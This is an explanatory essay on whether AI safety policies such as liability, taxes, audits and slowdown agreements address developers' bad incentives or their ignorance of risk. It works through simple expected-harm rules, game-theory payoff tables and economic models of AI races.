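# Do AI safety proposals fix bad incentives or ignorance?

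## What does it mean to blame AI risk on incentives or on ignorance?

Proposals to make the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safer include taxes on risky systems, laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause, better safety tests, licences, outside audits, and agreements between companies to slow down. Each proposal depends on some account of why a company would take too much risk. According to the incentive diagnosis, companies do so because they gain from speed and bear only part of the harm. According to the ignorance diagnosis, they do so because they misjudge the consequences of what they build, or cannot foresee them. Both diagnoses can be true of the same company, which is a large part of why it is hard to choose between policies.

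Both diagnoses appeared in an exchange in June 2024. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, had just published a guide to AI risk for donors. Barnes (2024) announced it in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One of the main points listed there was that AI companies were racing to build highly capable systems "without appropriate caution or restraint given the stakes at play". Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* added that governments had failed to act decisively. A condensed version of the guide explained the companies' lack of caution by arguing that they stood to earn enormous profits while society bore the costs, as it does when a chemical company pollutes a river or a large bank fails. It said competition made this worse because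 even well-meaning companies would have less and less to spend on dealing with the harms.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on AI forecasting, replied under Barnes's post three days later. He granted that AI imposes costs on outsiders, but said that any technology does and that AI is unusual in this respect only in the size of its effects, good and bad. He also doubted that fully informed developers would race towards a catastrophe that would kill them too. He thought the main problem was a "knowledge problem": "we cannot easily predict the results of deploying AI widely" over long periods. Developers might then act unwisely without having any incentive to act irresponsibly. Barnett wanted to separate the two ideas because they call for different policies. Large costs to outsiders, if benefits to outsiders do not outweigh them, could justify a tax on AI development or regulation with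 a similar effect. If the difficulty is prediction, research into how AI will unfold seems a more sensible response.

His first objection is weaker than it looks, because governments regulate pollution from chemical plants even though other industries pollute too. But the distinction between incentives and ignorance is sound, and worth making precise enough to apply to actual proposals.

### What the developer counts

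A negative externality is a harm from an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Brake failure could injure the people in the car, who might have paid more for a safer one. It could also injure a pedestrian, who had no part in the sale. The harm to the pedestrian is the externality. A positive externality is a benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides on the action.

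Askell and colleagues also report a standard result from the economics of product safety. If markets work well, and companies and customers have perfect information about the expected harm, companies invest the socially optimal amount in safety. Blaming incentives amounts to claiming that the first condition fails, and blaming ignorance to claiming that the second does. Askell and colleagues argue mostly about incentives. Competition can lead companies to race, developing AI faster than they would jointly choose, because each gains from being ahead. But the researchers add that a company with inaccurate information about its own product will underinvest in its safety.

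The private share of harm is the fraction of the total expected harm that the developer bears, whether through lawsuits, lost customers, fines or direct injury. It depends partly on the law, and *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) sets out the two main rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the law required. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives two reasons the injurer may not end up paying under either rule. The injurer may lack the money, or the victims may never sue.

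The largest AI companies seem able to pay for harms of ordinary size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major developers are "judgment-proof", the legal term for being too poor to pay damages. A company still couldn't fully pay for a harm that cost more than the whole company is worth. Companies avoiding lawsuits seems to be a more general problem than companies being unable to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, observes that AI harms are hard to trace to specific design choices, and that responsibility is spread across the company that trained the model, the companies that build products on it, and the users.

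Believed risk is the probability of harm that a developer acts on, which may differ from the best available estimate. If a chief executive speaks of grave danger in interviews but approves releases as if the danger were slight, the believed risk is low.

### A model with three factors

Put together, these terms give a simple rule. A developer goes ahead with a system if

gain > (private share of harm) × (believed risk) × (total harm)

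Suppose a developer would gain 5 units from a release that has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 10, twice the gain, so the release is a bad idea if nobody else benefits. But the developer would bear only 10% of any harm and believes the risk is 0.1%. It therefore calculates its expected loss as 0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.1, compares that with its gain of 5, and goes ahead.

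If we correct only the developer's belief, it counts an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1 and still goes ahead. If we instead keep the old belief but make the developer bear all the harm, it counts 1 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and still goes ahead. It stops only if we make both corrections, because it then counts the full expected harm of 10.

A remedy can thus be necessary even if it looks useless when tried alone. A government that funded excellent risk research, or one that imposed full liability, might see no change in this developer's conduct and wrongly conclude that its remedy did not work. Nor does it make sense to ask how much of the bad decision each fault caused, since each divides the developer's count by ten and together they reduce it to a hundredth of the true figure.

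Either correction would have to overshoot to stop the developer by itself. With a private share of 10%, the developer would have to believe the risk is above 5%, more than five times the true risk, so no honest information campaign could stop it. With a believed risk of 0.1%, it would have to bear more than 500% of the harm, which is possible only if penalties far exceed the damage. Two partial corrections can work together. A private share of 80% and a believed risk of 0.7% give the developer an expected loss of 5.6, which is enough to stop it.

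Because believed risk and private share are multiplied, the product is zero if either one is zero. If a developer believes there is no risk, increasing its private share has no effect because it expects never to pay. Chakravarty and colleagues make the related point that liability rules lead injurers to take the right amount of care only if they know the probability of harm. Even very alarming evidence gives a purely self-interested developer no reason to change course if its private share is zero.

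Better information can even lead to a worse decision. If the same developer overestimates the risk at 6%, it counts an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 6 and stops, which happens to be the right decision. If it learns the true risk, it counts an expected loss of 1 and goes ahead, because the mistaken belief no longer offsets the bad incentive.

The rule leaves out benefits to others, a serious omission for a technology that may speed up medicine or make goods cheaper. In the example, if outsiders would gain more than 5 from the release, the total benefit exceeds the expected harm of 10. A policy that made the developer count every harm but none of these outside benefits would then stop a worthwhile release. Barnett had covered this case with his condition about positive externalities. The rule also treats the decision as a yes or no, while a real developer chooses how fast to move and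 how much to spend on safety, and watches what its rivals do.

### Two tests

We can use the rule to ask two questions about any risky decision. Would the developer decide differently if it had full knowledge but its private share of the harm stayed the same? Would it decide differently if it bore all the harm but its beliefs stayed the same? The table gives one case for each combination of answers. In every case, the total harm is 1,000 and the true risk is 1%.

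| Gain | Private share | Believed risk | Harm counted now | With full knowledge alone | Bearing all the harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 0.1% | 0.6: goes ahead | 6: stops | 1: goes ahead |
| 5 | 10% | 0.6% | 0.6: goes ahead | 1: goes ahead | 6: stops |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1: goes ahead | 1: stops | 1: stops |
| 5 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1: goes ahead | 1: goes ahead | 1: goes ahead |

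The first row is a case of ignorance and the second a case of bad incentives. In the third row, where the gain is 0.5, either remedy is enough, so a government can pick the cheaper one. The fourth row is the original example, which needs both remedies. The third and fourth rows have the same private share and believed risk, so whether one remedy is enough can depend on the size of the gain.

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) develop a fuller model with the same core in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A single developer sells an AI system to a population of N households. Using the system may harm everyone, including people who did not buy it. The developer releases the system if the price it can charge is at least χ times the harm it expects, where χ measures the developer's own exposure. A planner acting for society would compare the value to the user with (N + χ) times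 the harm that society expects. So the private share in this model is χ/(N + χ). The economists consider a developer with no exposure (χ = 0) and one that suffers as much as one household (χ = 1). Even in the second case, with a million households, the share is about one in a million.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat beliefs separately. They assume that developers are more optimistic than society, which makes them take even more risk. They express the second test algebraically, showing that a tax on realised harm leads a developer to the right decision if it shares society's beliefs. The tax fails if the developer is too optimistic, because the developer then expects to pay little.

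In *TASRA*, the computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) classify large-scale harms from AI with a decision tree. The tree sorts harms first by whether one unified group is accountable for the technology and then, in order, by whether its creators expected it to have a major impact, expected it to pose a substantial risk, intended harm, and were acting for a state. Harms that are "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected" fit the ignorance diagnosis. "Willful indifference", where creators foresee a harm and allow it for profit or influence, fits the incentive diagnosis. The branch for harms with no single accountable creator, which Critch and Russell compare to a tragedy of the commons, also fits the incentive diagnosis, though more loosely.

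The tree is useful for thinking of ways things could go wrong, but it puts every case on exactly one branch. The developer in the worked example does not expect a substantial risk, so its case counts as "worse than expected", and the tree leaves out that the developer bears only a tenth of the harm. A regulator who relied on the tree would send this developer information, which would not be enough to stop it.

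Interviews with developers suggest that cases mixing ignorance and bad incentives are common. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. They asked separately about awareness of risks, motivation to deal with them, and ability to do so. On awareness, nine developers said the field was too new for established guidance or expertise, and one of them said no resources were available at all. On motivation, 22 mentioned the engineering effort that safeguards require, and 15 said they had limited responsibility for risks that arose in other teams' components or outside what they saw as their job. One dismissed regulatory concerns as "not really my concern". Developers usually had more reasons to avoid working on a risk than to work on it, unless they could tie it to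 business success.

The study is weak evidence about catastrophes because it mostly covered everyday risks, such as leaked data and unreliable answers, at one company, and everyone interviewed had already done some work on them. It shows that researchers can tell the two kinds of obstacle apart by interviewing people. It also identifies ability as a factor, which the three-factor rule leaves out. A developer may know about a danger and want to remove it but have no method that works.

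### Three kinds of ignorance

"Ignorance" covers situations that need different treatment, depending on who is ignorant. In the simplest case, nobody knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists gaps in scientific understanding first among its challenges. According to the report, developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A developer's belief may then match the best available estimate and still be poor, because the estimate itself is poor. No one can correct the developer, and applying the full-knowledge test means imagining what better science would reveal.

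Economists of law divide this case further into ambiguity and unawareness. Under ambiguity, people can list the possible outcomes but struggle to attach probabilities to them. Under unawareness, some outcome, or some link between an act and an outcome, has not occurred to them. Chakravarty and colleagues give the extreme example that nobody in the 1980s was aware that support for anti-Soviet fighters in Afghanistan could lead to the destruction of the World Trade Center. Asking experts for their probabilities may help with ambiguity, but it does little about a danger that none of them has thought of, which they in effect treat as having zero risk.

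A different problem arises when developers know something that others do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this information asymmetry as a separate challenge, which would remain even if researchers closed the scientific gaps. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up, and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as security and protecting intellectual property.

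For the purpose of choosing a remedy, an information asymmetry is an incentive problem rather than a case of ignorance, because the developer already has the information and decides as it does anyway. Secrecy reduces the share of the harm that the developer bears. Askell and colleagues point out that customers who cannot judge how risky a system is cannot adjust what they are willing to pay for it. Victims and courts without access to a company's records will also find it harder to show what caused an injury. Disclosure therefore affects the developer mainly through the developer's own costs, though it also informs the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, lists transparency requirements alongside regulation, liability and mandatory insurance as ways to make developers bear costs that now fall on others.

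Finally, others may know about a risk and the developer may not believe them. Guerreiro and colleagues call this disagreement and distinguish it from shared uncertainty. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the threat from AI, and Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have dismissed such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, an AI developer, until 2025. Another report is unlikely to settle a dispute between people who have read the earlier ones. A warning from a critic the company distrusts may not change how large it believes the risk is, while a test that both sides accepted in advance has a better chance of doing so.

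Saying that "others know" what a developer doesn't assumes that those others are right, although they are partly ignorant too. Guerreiro and colleagues assume rather than prove that welfare should be measured by the planner's beliefs. If the planner is wrong, the policy derived from the same equations would block a useful product. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) builds its case on this weakness. Regulation falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, so the best policy generally uses both.

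### Disagreement about values

Two people can agree on every probability and on who bears which losses, yet disagree about whether a developer is reckless, because they give different weight to the people who might be harmed. Future generations are the main example. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster growth. The answer depends partly on the discount rate, which is how much less people count later benefits and harms than present ones. The paper notes that this rate may reflect short-sightedness, limited reasoning, fear of one's own death or of human extinction, or a view about fairness between generations. Short-sightedness and limited reasoning are close to ignorance, while a view about fairness is a value, so an impatient decision alone doesn't show which of these produced it.

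Arguments about the future can mix incentives and ignorance in the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the reasons people give in debates about AI risk, records the claim that humans evolved to discount future generations. It also quotes two speakers who say a distant or highly uncertain timeline makes the risk less urgent, partly because future people would be better placed to act. The evolutionary claim is about what people care about, while the speakers' argument rests on a forecast that evidence about the pace of AI could overturn.

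Values also affect the diagnosis. In the worked example, the developer bears 100 of a total harm of 1,000. Suppose an observer adds the lives of future people and puts the total at 100,000. The developer still bears 100, so its share drops from 10% to 0.1%. With full knowledge alone, it would still count an expected harm of 1 and go ahead. But if it had to bear all the harm, it would count 100 and stop, even if it still mistakenly believed the risk was 0.1%. The second test now gives the opposite answer, although only the observer's values have changed. People who care a great deal about future generations thus have a reason to favour the incentive diagnosis that others do not share.

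Learning the true risk can also change how much a person cares about the future, which complicates the full-knowledge test. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models impatience as the result of two dangers, a person's own death and human extinction. People who expect to die can still care about their children's future, but extinction would end that future too. Someone who comes to believe that extinction is more likely therefore has less reason to make sacrifices for the future, even ones that would reduce the risk of extinction. If the developer in the example learns that the risk is 1% and gives the harm half its former weight as a result, the developer counts the harm as 0.5 instead of the 1 in the simple calculation.

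## If a catastrophe would also hit developers, why would informed ones risk it?

In May 2025 Matthew Barnett explained why he doubted that informed developers would race towards their own deaths. He was commenting on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the smartest humans at almost everything, until people are far more confident that it is safe. Sharpe says developers keep going because of a coordination problem. Everyone might privately agree that a headlong race is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others pull ahead.

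Barnett disputed this the next day. He pointed out that a company cannot confine extinction to outsiders, as a factory can with the harm from its waste, because extinction would also kill the engineers and investors who caused it. He expected the main benefits, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, to reach far beyond the first company to succeed. Because both the harm and the benefits spread so widely, he argued, each company's private calculation already contains "a big slice of the social calculus". Companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also hold billions of dollars in equity that a catastrophe would wipe out. If they seem to be racing anyway, he thought the reason was "epistemic, not game-theoretic", because they have different estimates of how much growth is worth and how steeply the risk rises as AI becomes more capable. This is the ignorance diagnosis applied to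 extinction, although Barnett spoke of disagreement and did not say whose estimates were wrong.

### One planner and no rivals

Barnett took his framework from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, a society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. The society should keep the AI running while

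δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If the AI brings growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the risk costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, so the society should run it. At a yearly risk of 2% the cost is 12%, and the society should never start.

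How long a society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and with a yearly risk of 1%, the best plan is to run it for 40 years. Survivors would be 55 times richer, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone died. If extra consumption loses its value faster (Jones sets a standard measure of risk aversion at 2), the society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. His second model treats the risk as a single gamble. With the same risk aversion, the society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, but up to 29% if AI would also raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

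Jones made up the risks of 1% and 2% to illustrate the trade-off, but two developers with the same stakes could still choose opposite policies because they disagreed by one percentage point about the risk, or because only one of them expected AI to lengthen lives. The model supports Barnett to that extent, but it contains a single social planner and no rivals, so it cannot settle whether rivals would race. To apply the model to real companies, Barnett must also assume that they weigh gains against losses in roughly the same proportion as society does.

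Jones's rule shows when that would hold. Population size cancels out because everyone receives the same growth and runs the same risk. A developer who cared about nobody else would then make the same choice as the planner, because they would bear only one person's share of the harm but also receive only one person's share of the benefit.

But developers can expect much more than an average share of the benefit. Suppose the AI would raise an executive's own consumption by 30% a year and everyone else's by 10%. With v at 6, the rule would allow the executive a yearly risk of up to 5%, compared with about 1.7% for society. Jones also points out that rich people should be less willing to take such gambles, which would lower the executive's limit. The two limits could end up equal, but the shared risk of extinction does not make them equal.

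### Caring about extinction and risking it anyway

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, argues that people might knowingly risk extinction even if they care whether it happens. In one of its two examples, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. They care about humanity, and they believe that the AI has bad motives and that moving resources to such systems is gradually taking power away from humans. But a single purchase adds very little to the problem, so they choose the AI to save money.

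The other example is closer to a developer's position. A person must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project. They think models will become an existential threat at some size, but they give this one only a 1% chance of being that dangerous. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1% risk to humanity's future counts for less than a tenth of their career. If stopping would end their career, they would stop only if they valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much.

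Neither person has misjudged the danger, and both would take the risk even without a rival. Barnett is right that developers can't escape extinction, but a developer's own death would be one among billions, so almost all of the loss would fall on other people. Timing also weakens his point about equity. Grace expected that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. In those scenarios, a founder could sell their shares, or enjoy the wealth for twenty years, before losing anything.

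Grace added that coordination problems make such choices more common. Someone who expects others to deploy a dangerous system anyway has less reason to hold back, because doing so would prevent little harm.

### The risk each racer adds

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote an early model of AI races, argued in his reply to Barnett that a developer facing a competitor counts "only the increment of risk over their competitor", not the whole risk it takes with the world. If AI wipes out humanity, the developer dies whichever company built it. But a slight lead can decide whether a company makes huge profits or goes bankrupt. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on its sales while its rivals earn margins of 50%. Some leaders also fear what their rivals would do with the power that AGI might bring. Shulman's example was Elon Musk, whose fear of Google's leadership controlling AGI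 was a major reason for founding OpenAI.

Risk can build up in small steps. One company takes slightly more risk to get ahead, which raises the danger its rivals face whatever they do. Each rival then considers how much its own next step would add to that danger, decides the increase is small, and takes the step. Differences in belief make the problem worse because the least worried company exposes the others to a high level of danger even when no one is pressuring it.

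Shulman expected that, if they had no competitors, most company leaders who believed they might build AGI would want a year or two for safety testing when they came close. He did not think companies secretly wanted a permanent ban on AI.

In 2019, Askell and colleagues described this kind of trap as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by neglecting safety to gain speed. They noted that a company might even think that winning with its own system would be worse than building nothing, and still release it because a rival winning seemed worse. They thought that other industries where speed is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals, mostly avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive.

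Their argument requires a real advantage to being first. They conceded that this advantage might be weak in AI, since later entrants can benefit from the leader's research and learn more about the market before they commit. They also noted that an ignorant company might defect without intending to. To an outsider, that company would look much like one racing deliberately.

In his answers, Barnett conceded that a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, that companies may therefore take more risk, and that progress would probably be slower without competition. But he thought Musk was unusual. Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft seemed to him to be conventional chief executives who want market share and profits, and who have no ambition to dominate the world that would justify a much higher risk of extinction. He said people would pursue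 AI eagerly even without competition, because they want longer lives and extraordinary wealth. He added that some incentives favor slowing AI down, because politicians who do so can take the credit while the whole world shares the losses from the delay.

By this point he was arguing mainly about the size of the effect. He doubted that the pace that suits companies is much faster than the pace that would suit society, and suggested checking whether companies lobby for slower progress.

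The answer about ordinary profit doesn't address Shulman's argument, because a company trying to avoid bankruptcy could find a little extra risk worthwhile even if it doesn't want power. Barnett's claim about size is harder to dismiss, since large enough benefits to outsiders could justify a fast pace.

Sharpe conceded that the sentence Barnett had attacked was not quite accurate and shifted some of the blame to motivated reasoning, but still saw a coordination problem. Sharpe imagined two people who agree that pressing a button has a 10% chance of killing them both. Whoever presses it gets $1 million if they survive, and each press makes the next one more dangerous. The two agree about every fact, yet each has a reason to press the button first if the other might press it.

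### A game with two developers

A similar game with fixed payoffs makes it easier to see when informed developers would race. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 5 and the other gets nothing. If both or neither race, each gets 2.5. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100, whoever causes it. There is no risk of catastrophe if both hold back, some risk if one races, and slightly more if both do. Both developers know the true risks.

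| Choices | One racer creates 10% risk, two create 12% | One racer creates 2% risk, two create 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2.5 each | 2.5 each |
| One races | Racer: 5 − 10 = −5; other: 0 − 10 = −10 | Racer: 5 − 2 = 3; other: 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Both race | 2.5 − 12 = −9.5 each | 2.5 − 2.4 = 0.1 each |

These payoffs include the prize even if a catastrophe follows, which makes sense if the profits come years before the catastrophe. Leaving out the prize when there is a catastrophe would change the payoffs slightly, but not which choice is best.

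When the risks are 10% and 12%, a developer whose rival holds back should hold back too, since 2.5 is better than −5. But if the rival races, the developer should race, since −9.5 is better than −10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both developers prefer mutual restraint and neither would gain by breaking it, but each needs to be confident enough in the other's restraint to hold back itself.

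When the risks are 2% and 2.4%, each developer does best by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3 rather than 2.5 if the rival holds back, and 0.1 rather than −2 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would be better off if they both held back, with 2.5 each instead of 0.1, but either would gain by breaking an agreement to do so.

In this game, Barnett's claim that extinction hits everyone is true and the developers agree on the facts, yet they can still face the coordination problem he denied. The game leaves out his other premise, that the benefits are widely shared. If each developer received 2.5 no matter who raced, racing would only add risk and neither would do it. Much of the dispute between Barnett and Shulman is therefore about how much a company gains by being ahead.

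The game also shows why Shulman's increment matters. A developer whose rival is racing faces a 10% risk of catastrophe if it holds back and a 12% risk if it races too. It weighs the extra two percentage points, an expected loss of 2, against a gain of 2.5. If a second racer added no risk, the catastrophe would not affect this choice, however terrible it was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) derives this result for a race already under way.

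Both versions have the same payoffs apart from risk, so the level of risk alone determines which incentive problem the developers have. Suppose a second racer always adds a fifth of the risk the first creates, as in the table. If a lone racer creates a risk below 2.5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and between 2.5% and 12.5% it is an assurance game. Above 12.5%, holding back is best even against a rival who races.

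Developers act on the risk they believe they face, so they may race because they underestimate it. If the true risks are 10% and 12% but both developers believe they are 2% and 2.4%, both will race, and neither will see a reason to keep an agreement. If they learn the truth, mutual restraint becomes stable, even though each developer's share of the harm is the same. But if the true risks are 2% and 2.4%, better information cannot help, and only a change in the payoffs will stop the race.

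Developers' beliefs about the risk also affect how much they must trust each other. At risks of 10% and 12%, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that its rival will too. At risks of 3% and 3.6%, it would need to be 79% confident. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that make cooperation easier. The other four concern payoffs: a larger gain if everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a larger loss if everyone defects. They add that an assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change that would solve the dilemma would also solve the assurance game.

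If only one developer learns the truth, the race continues. Suppose one knows that the risk is 10% if one developer races and 12% if both do, while the other still believes these figures are 2% and 2.4%. The optimist will race whatever its rival does. If the informed developer knows this, it will race too, because its expected payoff is −9.5 if it races and −10 if it doesn't. It then knowingly accepts a 12% chance of a catastrophe that it would suffer in full, because its rival underestimates the risk.

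### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think agreements to slow down are hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that they are wrong unless the risk is very low. In its model, the winner of the race gains W and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability q, each side loses D. Nothing happens if neither side builds. A side whose rival holds back can therefore expect (1 − q)W − qD from building, which is less than zero when

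q > W / (W + D)

The threshold probability of catastrophe is 10% if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because a side whose rival holds back cannot lose. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, so the post argues that an agreement could hold by such leaders' own estimates.

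The thresholds are only as reliable as the comparison between the benefit of winning and the harm of catastrophe. One commenter objected that a leader who gets safe and very powerful AI soon might live almost forever. Longer lives raised the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 4.9% to 29%, and they would raise the threshold here too. If winning were as good for the leader as catastrophe was bad, the threshold would be 50%. In the model behind these thresholds, racing is also the best response to a rival who races unless catastrophe is certain, because a second builder adds no danger. Two sides that distrust each other could therefore still race at a 40% risk of catastrophe.

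Similar reasoning applies to states, which can restrain the companies within their borders. Shulman thought that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from racing if they believed the danger was serious, but would need to be much more convinced to do so while competing with each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that treats its rival's choice as fixed will overestimate what it gains by racing.

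In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when two states would pause, assuming that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In their model, if the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause even if the other races. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

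Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, polls, summits and new safety institutes, none of which required a government to give up its position in the AI race. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that developers can build it safely.

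Some still defend the older view. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a paper for the think tank RAND, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In that game, each country sabotages the other, although cooperation would bring the highest growth.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace argues that going fast may not be in AI companies' own selfish interest, even though they say they are racing and plainly behave that way. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents. Seeing other cities do this would not be a good enough reason to pull in the biggest horse. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she questions the common assumption that coordinating to limit the danger is incredibly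 hard.

If Grace is right, some developers are ignorant of both the risk and the game they are playing. A developer that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma will not try to build trust, because it expects its rival to break any agreement. Explaining the mistake might be enough to start negotiations, but it would not be enough to end the race, because a developer that correctly expects its rival to keep racing may still do best by racing too.

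## How much of the racing do economic models blame on incentives?

In 2026 economists published several models of the AI race that assume the companies know how dangerous their work is, so any excess speed in the models comes from incentives. The models can show how strongly competition would have to reward speed before informed companies raced, and what would weaken that reward, but they can't show whether real companies are informed.

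### Splitting the race into its parts

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each company choose its capability share. If all three choose 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

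In the model, a catastrophe at one company wipes out all three. The danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI systems are, how quickly they are improving, and how much safety knowledge has built up. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower company reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control its systems. But it also spends more months at each level, exposed to the remaining danger. In the main version of the model, the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

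If they survive, one company wins commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's final value. Arriving early doesn't guarantee the win, but a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

The calculation turns on how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard H, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A total of 1.39 means a 75% chance. If a common rule set one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint value, they would accept another month whenever it cut H by at least 0.0025, or 0.25%, which is what they lose by receiving their profits a month later. A racing company demands a cut of 8.3%. That figure has three parts:

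- 0.25% is the same cost of waiting (discounting).
- 0.50% comes from the "hazard externality". Each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it wants three times as large a cut before it will wait.
- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

| Incentives at work | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
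|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (the race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest alone | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality alone | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the last 27 points, or 39% of the total. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

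The order in which the two incentives are removed matters because they multiply each other. A month's lead is worth 2.5% to a company through its better odds of winning. A company that counted all the hazard it added would give up that lead for a 2.5% cut in hazard, but one that counts only a third of it would require a 7.5% cut. Removing either incentive first also removes the danger that exists only when both are present, so that incentive gets the blame for it. The three-factor rule had the same difficulty dividing blame between a low private share and a mistaken belief. Averaging over the possible orders is a fair convention, but the average doesn't correspond to any company's behaviour.

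The average falls to 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%. Delay can then remove less risk, so a much weaker contest is enough to keep the companies at the same speed.

The contest and the hazard externality are both incentives, so the whole gap in the model comes from incentives, and neither 65% nor 44% is a split between incentives and ignorance. The model also covers only the companies' effects on one another. Even the common rule leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better AI, so the companies' best joint pace could still be wrong for society.

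Adding a company strengthens both incentives, because each company counts a smaller fraction of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. Two racing companies would put 11% of their computing power into capability research and run a 53% risk. Four would go to the limit of 95% and run an 81% risk. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given research share. If each new company adds its own danger instead, companies may race less hard, but total risk still rises as the number of companies grows from one to five in all the cases Gan computed.

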